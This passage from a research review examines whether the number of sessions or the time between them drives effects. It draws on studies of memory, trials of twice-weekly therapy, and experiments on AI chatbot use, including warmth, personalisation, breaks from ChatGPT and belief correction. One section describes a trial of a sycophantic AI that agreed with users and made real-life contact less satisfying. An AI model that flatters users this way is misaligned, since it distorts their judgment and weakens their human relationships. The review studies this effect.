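Cepeda and colleagues fitted a formula to these results that shows why the best gap moves. With *t* as the test delay and *g* as the gap, both in days,

recall = A × (1 + 0.011t)^−R

where A is recall immediately after the review and R is the speed of forgetting from then on. Both depend on the gap:

A = 0.76 + 0.24e^(−0.017g)

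R = 1 + 0.092 × [ln(g + 1) − 3.453]²

A falls as the gap grows, because people have forgotten more by the time they review. R also falls until the gap reaches about 31 days, then rises. Only A matters on an immediate test, so no gap is best. The later the test, the more R matters and the closer the best gap comes to 31 days. The formula never puts the best gap above 31 days, yet Cepeda and colleagues advise people who want to remember something for years to wait several months before reviewing. The formula summarizes results for delays of up to a year and shouldn't be used for longer ones.

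The researchers warn that compressing learning into too short a period is "likely to produce misleadingly high levels of immediate mastery". *Optimizing Distributed Practice*, a companion study by the same group, found the same rise and fall, and the best gap improved final recall by up to 150 percent.

### What happens between study sessions

Forgetting between sessions may explain the result, and on one account it is useful. *What you learn is more than what you see* explains that a longer gap makes an item harder to recall at the next session, and the extra effort strengthens the memory. Someone who reviews a fact after three minutes can recall it easily, so the review does little to strengthen the memory. If the gap is so long that they have forgotten the fact completely, they have to learn it again. Recall on the final test would therefore rise as the gap lengthened and later fall, as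 it did in the experiment.

Some other explanations fit the results less well. Short-term memory lasts for seconds or minutes, so even if a quick repetition is wasted because the fact is still there, that can't explain why a gap of three weeks beats a gap of one day. Another explanation is that a review helps only when the person has forgotten the fact entirely, but then recall would never decline as the gap grew.

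A different kind of explanation relies on *consolidation*, in which the brain stabilises a memory after a learning session. Smith and Scarf (2017), in *Spacing Repetitions Over Long Timescales*, review experiments with gaps of a day or more and argue that spacing affects both consolidation and *reconsolidation*, in which the brain stabilises a memory again after someone recalls it. If a second session comes too soon, the brain may not have finished consolidating the first. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* describes a computer model in which connections between brain cells change and stabilise over time. The model reproduces most of the pattern that Cepeda and colleagues found, which shows only that consolidation could produce it.

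Many researchers think that part of consolidation happens during sleep. People who reviewed the facts a day later had slept in between, unlike those who reviewed after three minutes. One night of sleep can't be the whole explanation, because the best gaps at the three longer test delays were 11 or 21 days. Sleep might still contribute, and researchers could test this by giving everyone a 12-hour gap, from morning to evening for half of them and from evening to morning for the rest. Both groups would have the same number of sessions and the same spacing, and would differ only in the night's sleep and the time of day.

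Forgetting and consolidation may both operate at once, and both need time. Packing the same reviews into an afternoon leaves little room for either.

### Twice-weekly therapy for depression

Shorter gaps between sessions can also appear to give better results. Bruijniks, Lemmens and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of once- versus twice-weekly sessions on psychotherapy outcomes*, randomly assigned 200 Dutch patients with depression to once-weekly or twice-weekly sessions of one of two talking therapies. Both schedules allowed up to 20 sessions. The first 16 took eight weeks for the twice-weekly patients and 16 weeks for the others, and the last four were every two weeks for everyone. Patients who started treatment had 16.5 sessions on average, and the number of sessions did not differ significantly between the schedules.

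Six months after treatment began, the twice-weekly patients scored 3.85 points lower than the weekly patients on a 63-point depression questionnaire, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Sixteen of the twice-weekly patients had dropped out of the planned treatment, compared with 32 of the weekly patients. The difference in symptoms was almost the same among those who completed the treatment, so dropouts alone don't explain the advantage.

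Bruijniks and colleagues expected twice-weekly patients to do better because they would remember more of each session by the next one, and so become better at using what they learned. In this explanation, forgetting between sessions is harmful, whereas in the explanation of fact learning it makes the next review more effective. Each therapy session builds on the one before, so a patient who has forgotten the last session may need part of the hour to go over it again. The researchers also suggest that meeting more often may strengthen the relationship with the therapist and keep patients motivated.

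Both explanations assume that sessions worked better when they were closer together, but the timing of the test may explain the result more simply. Treatment lasted an average of 113 days on the twice-weekly schedule and 170 days on the weekly one, so at six months the twice-weekly patients had been finished for about ten weeks and the weekly patients for about two. Bruijniks and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in treatment length may have confounded the effect of frequency.

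They also report average scores for every month, so the schedules can be compared at other points. The table shows how far scores had fallen since the first session, averaged across the two therapies.

| Comparison | Twice weekly | Once weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Same date | 11.6 points (month 6) | 7.7 points (month 6) |
| After about 16 sessions | 5.6 points (month 2) | 7.3 points (month 4) |
| Within two weeks of the end of treatment | 8.2 points (month 4) | 7.7 points (month 6) |

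The twice-weekly patients were almost four points ahead on the same date, but only half a point ahead at a similar test delay. After about 16 sessions each, the weekly patients were slightly ahead. These comparisons are rough because around three in ten patients didn't answer in any given month, and the scores vary enough to make the uncertainty about five points either way. A real benefit of closer sessions could therefore have gone undetected.

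Even so, we would expect this pattern if each session helped equally on either schedule and patients kept improving after treatment ended. The twice-weekly patients would be ahead at six months because they had finished sooner and had more time to recover. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether that later improvement came from the therapy or would have happened anyway. The twice-weekly patients also filled in the questionnaire twice as often in the early months, which Bruijniks and colleagues say may have lowered their scores slightly.

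If finishing sooner explains the twice-weekly patients' lead at six months, the weekly patients should eventually catch up. In *Long-term outcomes of once weekly v. twice weekly sessions* (Bruijniks, Hollon and colleagues, 2024), the lead was 3.17 points at nine months, 0.72 at a year and 1.46 at two years. The last two differences were not statistically significant. By two years, 37.5 percent of scores were missing and about half the patients in each arm had received further treatment, so a small lasting advantage remains possible. Still, most of the six-month lead seems to depend on when the researchers measured it.

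Doctors still have good reason to prefer the faster schedule, since patients spend fewer months depressed and fewer of them drop out. But getting better sooner is different from getting more out of each session, and the distinction matters for research on AI. *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health*, by McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, cites the faster improvement with twice-weekly therapy as a sign that the concentration of sessions matters beyond their total. Patients would also improve faster if only the total mattered, because they would reach the same number of sessions sooner.

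### A rule and how to test it

These cases suggest that spacing matters when something relevant to the outcome happens between sessions. The mice learned more from a reward when more time had passed since the last one. When people learned facts, forgetting made the next review harder and more useful, and consolidation may have prepared the memory for that review. Patients with depression may forget what they discussed between sessions, or continue to recover.

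For spacing to matter, the process must also still be under way at the gaps a study compares. If the brain finished stabilising a memory within an hour, it would make no difference whether the next session came a day or a week later. That may be why daily and weekly trauma therapy gave such similar results, although those trials could have missed a modest effect.

The rule is almost impossible to refute when stated this loosely, because something always happens between sessions and a researcher can pick whichever process fits the result. Researchers can test it if they name the process and estimate its speed before they see the outcome. Burke and colleagues did something close to this. They could reject overnight consolidation as a plausible reason for the faster learning with long gaps, because mice that had the same nights but short gaps learned slowly.

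Two kinds of result would count against a process proposed to explain a spacing effect. First, the effect might survive when researchers block the process. If forgetting explains the advantage of twice-weekly therapy, for instance, that advantage should shrink when weekly patients reread a summary of their last session halfway through the week. Second, the process might clearly differ between schedules without changing the outcome. If weekly patients remembered much less of each session but improved just as much, within a narrow margin and at the same test delay, forgetting would not affect their recovery.

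The rule would fail if the schedule itself changed the result. For example, patients might take two appointments a week as a sign that their treatment is serious and improve for that reason, even if nothing in the days between sessions affected them. Researchers could test this by telling some patients in each arm that their schedule is the intensive one and checking whether the label changes the outcome as much as the spacing does.

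## What can the AI experiments run so far say about count and time?

Searches up to October 2026 found no experiment that gave everyone the same number of AI conversations and randomly assigned the gaps between them. Deactivation experiments, in which people give up AI for a while, test the effect of a break rather than the pace of use. Trials that follow AI users for days or weeks put everyone on the same schedule and vary something else, such as how warm the AI is or whether it remembers earlier conversations.

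The timetables are also similar. Early chatbot and robot studies were fairly slow, with seven chatbot conversations over three weeks or ten robot sessions over five. Newer trials schedule four to seven sessions a week, and those with more sessions mostly last longer. Pooling their results therefore wouldn't separate count from time, even if all the trials had used the same AI and the same questions.

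### Twenty conversations against one

Kirk and colleagues come closest to varying the count alone. Their weekday trial enrolled 2,028 people for 20 conversations in four weeks. (The paper's figure of 21 sessions appears to include the opening survey.) Another 1,506 people had one session and answered a survey five weeks later. Both groups had roughly a month between their first conversation and the final survey, but one group had 20 times as many conversations, which is the reverse of a fixed-count design.

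If the researchers had assigned people to the two groups at random, a difference in the final survey would have to come from the 19 conversations after the first, or from the routine around them. The first conversation and the passage of time could not explain it, because both groups had that conversation and a month for its effects to develop. The comparison still wouldn't show whether 19 conversations in one week would have the same effect.

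The researchers did not randomise people between the groups, but they randomly assigned warm and cool models within each one, so the effect of warmth can be compared across groups. Among the daily users, warm models raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points out of 100, relative to cool ones. Among people who had a single conversation, the difference five weeks later was 1.3 points and not statistically significant. For the belief that AI really is conscious, the differences were 4.9 and 0.9 points. Having more AI enthusiasts in the daily group would have raised scores for warm and cool models alike, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The comparison therefore relies on a weaker assumption, that warmth would affect both groups equally given the same exposure. This is plausible because both groups came from the same recruitment site under the same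 quotas.

The comparison between the two effects is less decisive than it looks. The confidence interval for the 5.8-point effect implies a standard error of about 1.3 points. Even if the smaller single-session trial was just as precise, the 4.5-point difference between the effects has a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 8 points. The effect of warmth may also have been larger right after the single conversation and then faded over the five weeks before the survey.

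One outcome avoids that delay. At the end of each trial, the researchers told people that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. About 44 percent of the daily users said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were 2.02 times those of the single-session group, which implies a rate of about 28 percent in that group. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "twice as likely", which is true of the odds but not of the rate. Dropout doesn't explain the difference. About 9 percent of people dropped out of the daily conversations, and even if none of them would have said goodbye, the daily group's rate would still have been about 40 percent.

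Both groups made this choice straight after their last conversation, so the test delay was the same. But the daily users had first used the AI 25 days earlier and the others less than an hour earlier, so the groups again differed in both count and elapsed time. A third group could have separated count from time by having one conversation on the first day and another on the last. It would have matched the daily users on elapsed time and test delay, but with 2 conversations instead of 20.

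The count is slightly uncertain because daily users also had three weekly discussion tasks, about moral dilemmas, giving to charity and whether they wanted to continue with the study. If each task counts as a conversation, daily users had up to 32 conversations.

Kirk and colleagues also reported that after the month, people who discussed politics with the AI every weekday had better emotional health than people who had one session, while those who discussed their feelings did not differ from the one-session group. The reported improvement is 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. The estimate should lie near the middle of the interval, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. The daily users also had a regular paid task for a month, which may have helped them whatever they talked about.

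### A shrinking gap and a late jump

Over the daily trial, the warm models' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points to 4. Random assignment rules out some explanations for this. A holiday, or growing boredom with the questionnaires, would probably lower the ratings of both kinds of model and leave the gap unchanged. Kirk and colleagues ran the model themselves, so an update from its developer can't be responsible. The cause must affect warm and cool models differently, but it could still depend on the number of conversations or on the time elapsed.

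The effect of topic shows the same pattern. Among people randomly assigned to discuss either their personal lives or British policy, personal conversations were 2.6 points more engaging at first, but the gap shrank by about 0.2 points per session and was gone after about 12 sessions. People may have run out of personal matters to discuss, in which case 20 personal conversations in four days would lose their appeal faster per session than 20 over 20 weeks. If people instead tire of the format, the pace should matter much less.

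Sadness at the end of each week followed a different pattern, and Kirk and colleagues report that the final week drove its increase. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The straight line fitted to these ratings rises by 1.92 points a week, which on its own could suggest slowly growing attachment. But a line through four weekly averages has that slope whether sadness rises by 1.92 points each week or stays flat for three weeks and then jumps by 6.4 points.

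Conversations resumed on the Monday after each of the first three Fridays but ended for good on the fourth Friday. The late rise may therefore reflect the approaching end of the study and have little to do with the 20 conversations or the four weeks.

To tell whether the sadness comes from the number of sessions or from the coming end, researchers need some people who reach session 20 and expect to continue. They could randomly assign people to 20 or 40 sessions, tell them which in advance, and compare the groups at session 20. If the coming end causes the sadness, only the people about to finish should show the jump in sadness. Giving everyone 20 sessions, over 5 days for one group and 20 days for the other, would not settle the question. Both groups would face the end at session 20 and become sad then, so the result would look like an effect of the number of sessions.

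This also affects the trial's most worrying figure. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of people came to like the AI less but became sadder at the end of the week, which they treat as a sign of dependency. Someone who felt sad only on the last Friday could fall into this group. The comparison between models is more reliable, because everyone faced the same ending. It suggests one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cool one. But a warm model might make the ending itself sadder without having made people more dependent beforehand.

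### When session, day and topic change together

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 992 people discussed relationship advice with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the AI. One had no personal information, one received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a survey the person had filled in before the study.

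People felt closer to the AI as the week went on. Closeness ratings rose by 0.15 points per session with the AI that had no personal information, 0.18 with the one that had summaries and 0.13 with the one that had a profile, but these rates did not differ significantly. Ratings of the AI's competence and usefulness also rose, by 0.14 points per session. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that "repeated exposure" drove these changes more than personalisation did.

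The trial supports the part about personalisation, because the researchers assigned it at random. The part about repeated exposure is less certain, because session number and day again rose together, and the assigned topic also changed each day. People began by describing an ideal relationship, moved on to how they show appreciation, and then discussed their boundaries with someone in their life. A conversation about a real person who drains your energy is likely to be more intimate than one about ideals, regardless of how many conversations came before it. That might explain why people rated their conversations as deeper as the week went on. Giving each person the topics in a random order would have ruled out this explanation.

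Dropout can't explain the rising averages, because the same 992 people rated every session. But the analysis leaves out about a tenth of the people who started, and they might have warmed to the AI less.

The spacing between sessions in the trial also varied in ways that weren't planned. Each session opened at noon and stayed open until ten the next morning, so a person could finish one session just before it closed and start the next two hours later, or leave almost two days between them. The time from the first session to the fifth could range from about 74 to 118 hours, while the number of sessions stayed at five for everyone. The time stamps could show whether closeness grew faster with longer gaps, but this evidence would only be suggestive because people picked their own hours. Assigning the hours at random in a future trial would turn the same timetable into a small experiment on spacing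 at almost no extra cost.

### Three weeks of agreement

The trial with the widest range of comparison groups tested sycophantic AI. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of three AI systems or to no AI. The sycophantic system agreed with people's views, the neutral one stayed impartial, and the challenging one questioned them. The AI users had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, four a week for three weeks.

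People with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. Both groups had the same timetable, so the difference comes from the sycophancy, and the comparison can't show whether the number of conversations or the three weeks mattered. The 0.19-point difference could have been there after the first conversation or built up gradually, although the paper's full title says that sycophantic AI has this effect "over time".

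In a separate experiment in the same paper, 592 people had a single conversation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them than those who talked to the neutral one. The three-week trial measured different outcomes, so the results can't be used to compare 1 conversation with 12. Asking the same question in both studies would have allowed the kind of comparison that Kirk and colleagues' data permit.

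The group without AI answered questionnaires only at the start and the end, while the AI users also answered them after every session and every week. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the extra questions or the routine rather than from the AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* had a better-matched control group, which played word games on the same 21 days that the others chatted with the companion app Replika. Both groups took the same four surveys.

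This control group isolates what the chatbot adds to a daily routine, but not whether any difference comes from the 21 conversations or the 21 days. The paper's background section has the same ambiguity. It cites earlier research suggesting that relationships with AI take approximately one week of regular engagement to form, which could mean seven days or seven conversations. Someone who talks to a chatbot only on Sundays would take about seven weeks to have seven conversations.

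### What a flat line can show

We learn more from a study with a single timetable when an outcome stays the same than when it changes. If people give the same answer after 4 sessions in one week as after 12 sessions in three weeks, then neither the 8 extra sessions nor the two extra weeks made a difference, unless their effects cancelled out. For example, practice could make an AI seem more useful while boredom made it seem less so, but it would be a coincidence if the two effects were exactly equal.

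Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people a sycophantic or neutral AI and asked each week how inclined they were to consult it for advice, and how inclined they were to consult close friends and family. People preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted for all three weeks. People had had about four conversations by the first weekly survey, so most of the effect seems to have developed by then. Whether it depended on the number of conversations or the time elapsed is unknown. The survey before the study asked about AI chatbots in general, not the assigned one, so it can't serve as a baseline for measuring change within the first week.

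Akbulut and colleagues measured one flat trend precisely. People's ratings of how appropriate they found the AI's responses changed by −0.001 points per session, with a standard error of 0.02. Over the four steps from the first session to the fifth, the 90 percent interval runs from about −0.14 to +0.13 points. Each end of that interval is roughly 0.16 standard deviations from zero, using the standard deviation behind the researchers' effect sizes, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations.

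Whether a result looks flat over time also depends on when measurement starts. Kirk and colleagues first asked about attachment after five conversations. In the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, the "initial" score for emotional dependence came after a week of use. If people form an attachment in their first few conversations and change little afterwards, both trials would record a stable level and miss the change.

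### Trials that disagree about feeling understood

Closeness rose over five days in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral AI systems over three weeks. But over four weeks of weekday conversations, Kirk and colleagues found that a combined measure of feeling connected, feeling understood and feeling that the AI was aware of one's thoughts fell by 1.7 points out of 100 per week.

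If people feel more understood for the first dozen conversations and less so afterwards, Kirk and colleagues should have seen a rise between the first Friday, after 5 conversations, and the second, after 10. If the feeling instead depends on time and grows for three weeks, it should have grown for most of their trial. A sharp fall near the end could still make the overall slope negative, so the average trend doesn't rule out either explanation.

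Pace doesn't explain the disagreement in any simple way either. The feeling rose with four sessions a week and with one every day, but fell with five a week. The trials also used different models, topics and questions. Half the people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues discussed government policy with an AI that argued for one side, which is unlikely to make people feel understood. These differences could easily outweigh any effect of the schedule, so researchers can't compare existing trials as if they were arms of a single experiment on spacing.

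The trials agree more about the AI's memory of the user, which most of these changes don't require. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the AI kept nothing from one conversation to the next, yet people felt increasingly understood. Akbulut and colleagues found that closeness grew about as fast without stored summaries as with them. Kirk and colleagues also assigned memory at random, and it made no significant difference to how engaging people found the AI.

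Personal disclosure may be an exception. Akbulut and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information in people's messages. The count rose by 0.16 per session with the AI that had no personal information, and by a further 0.10 per session with the AI that had summaries of earlier conversations. Session and day coincide here as well, but the stored summaries grow only when a conversation takes place. If memory does increase disclosure, the extra rise is more likely to depend on the number of conversations than on the number of days. The result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests, so it would be worth testing in a fixed-count experiment, with memory on for half the participants in each arm.

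### When people choose their own pace

Fang and colleagues kept the study period fixed at a month while the amount of use varied. Participants were supposed to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, but their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. After adjustment for starting scores, heavier users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end of the month.

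People chose how long to talk, so their feelings may have caused the heavy use. Someone whose relationship breaks up in the second week may talk to a chatbot more and also be lonelier at the end of the month. Measuring their loneliness on day 1 wouldn't capture the effect of the breakup. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell how loneliness would have changed over the month anyway. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could be responsible.

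Random assignment to text or voice changed how long people talked, but it can't serve as an instrument for the effect of minutes, because voice also affects people in other ways. Among people with equal minutes, voice users were less dependent than text users. Randomly asking some people to use the AI for five minutes a day and others for fifteen would give a much clearer answer.

Only one study looks at how people spread their AI sessions over time. McAlister and colleagues linked survey answers from 112 users of Mental, an app whose AI provides mental health support, to records of their sessions. They grouped users by whether their sessions tended to be long or short and whether their use was concentrated on particular days or spread evenly. People with long sessions and concentrated use had the fewest symptoms, averaging 2.7 out of 21 for anxiety and 3.5 out of 24 for depression. People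 with short sessions and evenly spread use averaged 10.0 for anxiety and 10.6 for depression.

These differences are large, but the researchers measured symptoms only once, so they can't tell which came first. People who feel well may open the app occasionally for a long talk, while people who feel bad may open it briefly every day. The records go back to October 2024, but the survey took place in February and March 2026 and covered only the previous two weeks. It included people who no longer used the app, so some sessions may have taken place many months before the symptoms.

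The number of sessions also varied between people. The main analysis adjusted for total minutes but not for the number of sessions, so that number could explain a difference between long and short sessions.

The measure of concentration also ignores the order of the days, so it can't distinguish a spaced schedule from a massed one. McAlister and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when every day has the same amount of use and approaches 1 when a few days have nearly all of it. Suppose two people each have five equal sessions in 50 days, one with a session every ten days and the other with all five on consecutive days. If the calculation includes the days without use, both score 0.9, because 5 of the 50 days contain all the use. If it leaves those days out, both score 0. To describe spacing, researchers would have to record the gaps between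 sessions.

It is also unclear how independent the study is. The researchers work for a company called Fit Minded, and a company called The Path makes the app. The survey was part of routine business operations, and the company offered each respondent a $20 gift card. The researchers' declared interests are worth checking before relying on the results. The researchers call the findings preliminary and say they need replication.

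### The designs side by side

The table covers the trials with several sessions and the one observational study. Its last row describes the missing experiment, with illustrative numbers.

| Study | Schedule | People | Assigned at random | What the design can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, daily trial | 20 conversations in 4 weeks | 2,028 | Warmth, topic, memory | Effects of warmth, and whether they change during the month | Whether count, time or the approaching end changes them |
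| Kirk and colleagues, daily users against single-session users | 20 conversations or 1, with a final survey after 4 or 5 weeks | 2,028 and 1,506 | Nothing between the groups | Whether warmth matters more after more conversations, if both groups respond to it alike | Fading before the survey, and other differences between the groups |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 conversations in 5 days | 992 | Type of personalisation | Effects of personalisation | Whether session, day or topic causes the trends |
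| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in 3 weeks | 1,364 | AI style or no AI | Effects of sycophancy on this schedule | Whether they depend on count or time |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 21 daily chats or word games | 183 | Chatbot or games | What a chatbot adds to a daily routine | Whether count or time matters |
| Fang and colleagues | Daily use for 28 days | 981 | Text or voice, topic | Effects of voice and topic | Whether heavy use causes loneliness or results from it |
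| McAlister and colleagues | Chosen by users | 112 | Nothing | Associations between patterns of use and symptoms | Direction of cause, number of sessions, actual spacing |
| None found | 20 conversations in 5 or 20 days | – | Spacing | Whether timing matters when the count is fixed | What each conversation adds |

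## What does a break in AI use reveal?

During a break in AI use, days pass while the number of sessions stays the same. Suppose people who have had 20 conversations with an AI system feel closer to it than people who have had none. Researchers then block access to the system for four weeks and question both groups again. If the difference has shrunk, recent use was maintaining it. If it is unchanged, the effect could last at least four weeks without further use. If it has grown, the conversations started a change that took time to develop.

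An effect that depends only on the number of sessions would stay the same during the break. An effect that fades depends on how recently people used the AI, so neither the number of sessions nor the time since the first one is enough to predict it.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319). All used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84 percent used it mostly for productivity. The one-day group was the control, and its short break made the purpose of the study harder to guess.

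A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. For other AI phone apps, the researchers had to rely on what people told them. Among those who finished, 81 percent of the 14-day group and 92 percent of the control group kept to their break.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group (p = 0.028). Two weeks after that group could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey (p = 0.016). This doesn't show that the effect grew, because the first figure averages over the whole break, while the second comes from a single date and a different statistical model. The margins of error implied by the p-values, about 0.09 and 0.13, are also larger than the 0.06 gap between the two figures.

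Both effects are also well below the 0.30 standard deviations the study was designed to detect, as Dolan (2026) points out in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*. Small effects that barely reach significance are often overestimates. The paper is a preprint, and an OpenAI grant helped pay the participants, though the researchers say the company had no role in the study.

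By the end of the break, the same amount of time had passed since both groups first used ChatGPT, but the 14-day group had missed 13 more days of use. For someone who had used it daily for two years, that is less than 2 percent of their total days of use. If loneliness depended on the total number of sessions, it would hardly have changed. The change therefore probably reflects recent use or what people did during the break.

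Some differences widened as the break went on. Compared with the control group, the 14-day group's time spent socialising rose by 0.024 standard deviations a day, or about 0.3 over the two weeks. The 14-day group had no AI sessions in that time, so the gap grew either because of the days without AI or because the control group kept having sessions.

Feelings of competence and autonomy differed only at the follow-up, when the 14-day group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may take longer to develop. But by then people had AI back, and they may have felt more capable because they had managed without it and now had its help again. A group that stayed off AI for all four weeks could separate these explanations, since it should also show higher scores if time alone produces them. The difference between groups may also have changed little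 between the two dates, with the earlier one just missing significance.

The follow-up doesn't show what happens when people go back to their old habits, either. The 14-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time with AI than the control group. Account records from 326 people showed no significant difference in use, so it isn't clear how much less they actually used it. If they did use it less, their loneliness may have stayed lower because they kept up part of the break.

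More people also dropped out of the control group, which stood to earn a bonus of $5.71 rather than $80. The follow-up reached 76 percent of the 14-day group and 66 percent of the control group. In correcting for this difference, the researchers assumed that the people who dropped out resembled remaining participants with similar recorded answers.

### What people do instead

People who can't use AI may turn to other people instead, for example by ringing their mother for a recipe. In 8 percent of written answers from the 14-day group, people said they had turned to others for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI, and in 19 percent they described seeking more contact in general. Loneliness may have fallen because of this contact rather than the absence of AI, and it might not have changed if everyone had switched to a search engine. In an exploratory analysis by Zhao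 and colleagues, people who socialised more after one week tended to be less lonely at the end, which fits the explanation that contact reduced loneliness. However, the researchers did not randomly assign how much people socialised.

What people replace AI with during a break depends on what they used it for. According to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), people trying to quit role-play chatbots turn to writing stories, drawing, gaming and role-playing with other people. A break might affect loneliness very differently in someone who replaces AI with solitary games than in someone who asks colleagues for help instead.

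People may also miss the system, or the work it did for them. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), 11 people in South Korea kept diaries while they gave up language models for four working days, a period the researchers chose to capture disruption at work. A mood survey on the second day of a break may mostly measure this kind of disruption. Sadness about losing access can also begin before the break starts, as it may have in the last week of the daily trial by Kirk and colleagues. Researchers need several measurements during a break to separate a brief reaction from a lasting change.

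A drop in performance is similarly ambiguous. If someone writes worse reports without AI, their skills may have declined, or they may simply lack a useful tool. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) argues that researchers can distinguish these explanations only by comparing people with different histories of use. If people who never used AI write equally poor reports without it, the drop is not evidence that using AI damaged the person's skills.

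In a reanalysis of an experiment in 44 high-school maths classrooms, students with an AI tutor scored 0.36 higher than the control group during practice, on a scale from 0 to 1. On an exam without AI a few minutes later, the difference was −0.004, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.03. Learning had little time to fade between the two, so most of the practice gain must have come from having the tutor's help.

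Breaks that people choose are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 users of the companion app Character.AI, 108 of whom had stopped by the second survey. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to continue, so those who quit already differed from those who stayed. Random assignment removes this difference only among people willing to take part. Everyone in the trial by Zhao and colleagues had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial excluded anyone who would refuse, as some software developers now refuse to work without AI.

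### Years of use or minutes per day

Zhao and colleagues also found that the 14-day break reduced loneliness more, relative to the control group, among people who had had their ChatGPT accounts longer (β = −0.109, p = 0.021). The time people spent with AI each day made no detectable difference to the break's effect (β = 0.002, p = 0.965). If the first coefficient is per standard deviation of account age, as is usual, the break reduced loneliness by about 0.21 standard deviations among people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average, and had almost no effect on people whose accounts were one standard deviation newer than average.

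This suggests that elapsed time matters. Zhao and colleagues propose that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so stopping changes more of a long-term user's day. Someone who has asked ChatGPT for advice since 2023 may have lost the habit of asking friends, while someone who started last month still has it.

The researchers could randomise the break but not when people opened their accounts. They balanced the two groups on account age, so they could fairly estimate the break's effect among both old and new users. But early adopters may differ from later ones in age, occupation or the number of friends they can turn to, and any of these could make a break more helpful.

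People with older accounts have usually had more conversations, so the apparent effect of time could be an effect of the number of conversations.

The data don't clearly show that account age changes the effect of the break more than daily time does. If only total use mattered, doubling either one should change the effect by the same amount, because each doubles the total. The near-zero coefficient for daily time is only weak evidence against this. If the researchers estimated it about as precisely as the one for account age, its 95 percent interval runs from −0.09 to 0.09. The difference between the two coefficients is 0.11, with an interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.24 if their errors are independent, which includes zero.

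Daily time is also the harder of the two to measure. People estimated it themselves, and random errors in such estimates tend to hide a real relationship. The estimates also describe recent habits, and someone who uses AI for an hour a day now may have used it for five minutes a day two years ago.

Researchers could run a better test by recruiting people who rarely use AI and randomly assigning them to use it for 10 or 30 minutes a day, for one or three months, before a two-week break. The group with 30 minutes a day for one month would have the same total use as the group with 10 minutes a day for three months. If only total use matters, the break should affect those two groups equally.

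### What lasts after the conversations end

Researchers can also study persistence by questioning people weeks after a single conversation. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who believed a false claim about psychology, such as that we use only 10 percent of our brains. They randomly assigned each person to have a three-round conversation in which an AI challenged their strongest false belief, to read a textbook-style passage on the subject, or to chat with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Participants rated the belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before the session and three times afterwards. The table gives the average ratings for people who answered every time.

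| | Before | Right after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective AI conversation | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated AI conversation | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

Most of the corrective conversation's effect lasted two months. Using data from all participants, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues estimate that its advantage over an unrelated conversation fell from 36.6 to 20.8 points. Over that time, belief rose by 6.0 points in the group that had the corrective conversation and fell by 9.8 points in the control group, which had the unrelated one. The control group's fall therefore accounts for about 62 percent of the shrinkage. Part of that fall may be a statistical effect, because the researchers had picked each person's highest rating, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower the next time.

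Corbett and Tangen concluded that the corrective conversation and the textbook had converged by two months, because the difference was no longer significant. In the reanalysis, the AI's lead over the textbook was 9.8 points at first and 8.2 at two months. The estimated decline of 1.6 points has an interval from −5.1 to 8.2, so the lead may have grown by half or nearly disappeared.

The control group also changed in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup*, the trial of a single chatbot session. Between one week and one month, distress fell by another 1.5 points among people who had talked to the chatbot and by 2.6 among those who hadn't. The chatbot's advantage therefore shrank, although the difference between the two falls was not significant. Without a control group, the chatbot users' continued improvement would have looked like a growing effect.

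Persistence varies widely between outcomes:

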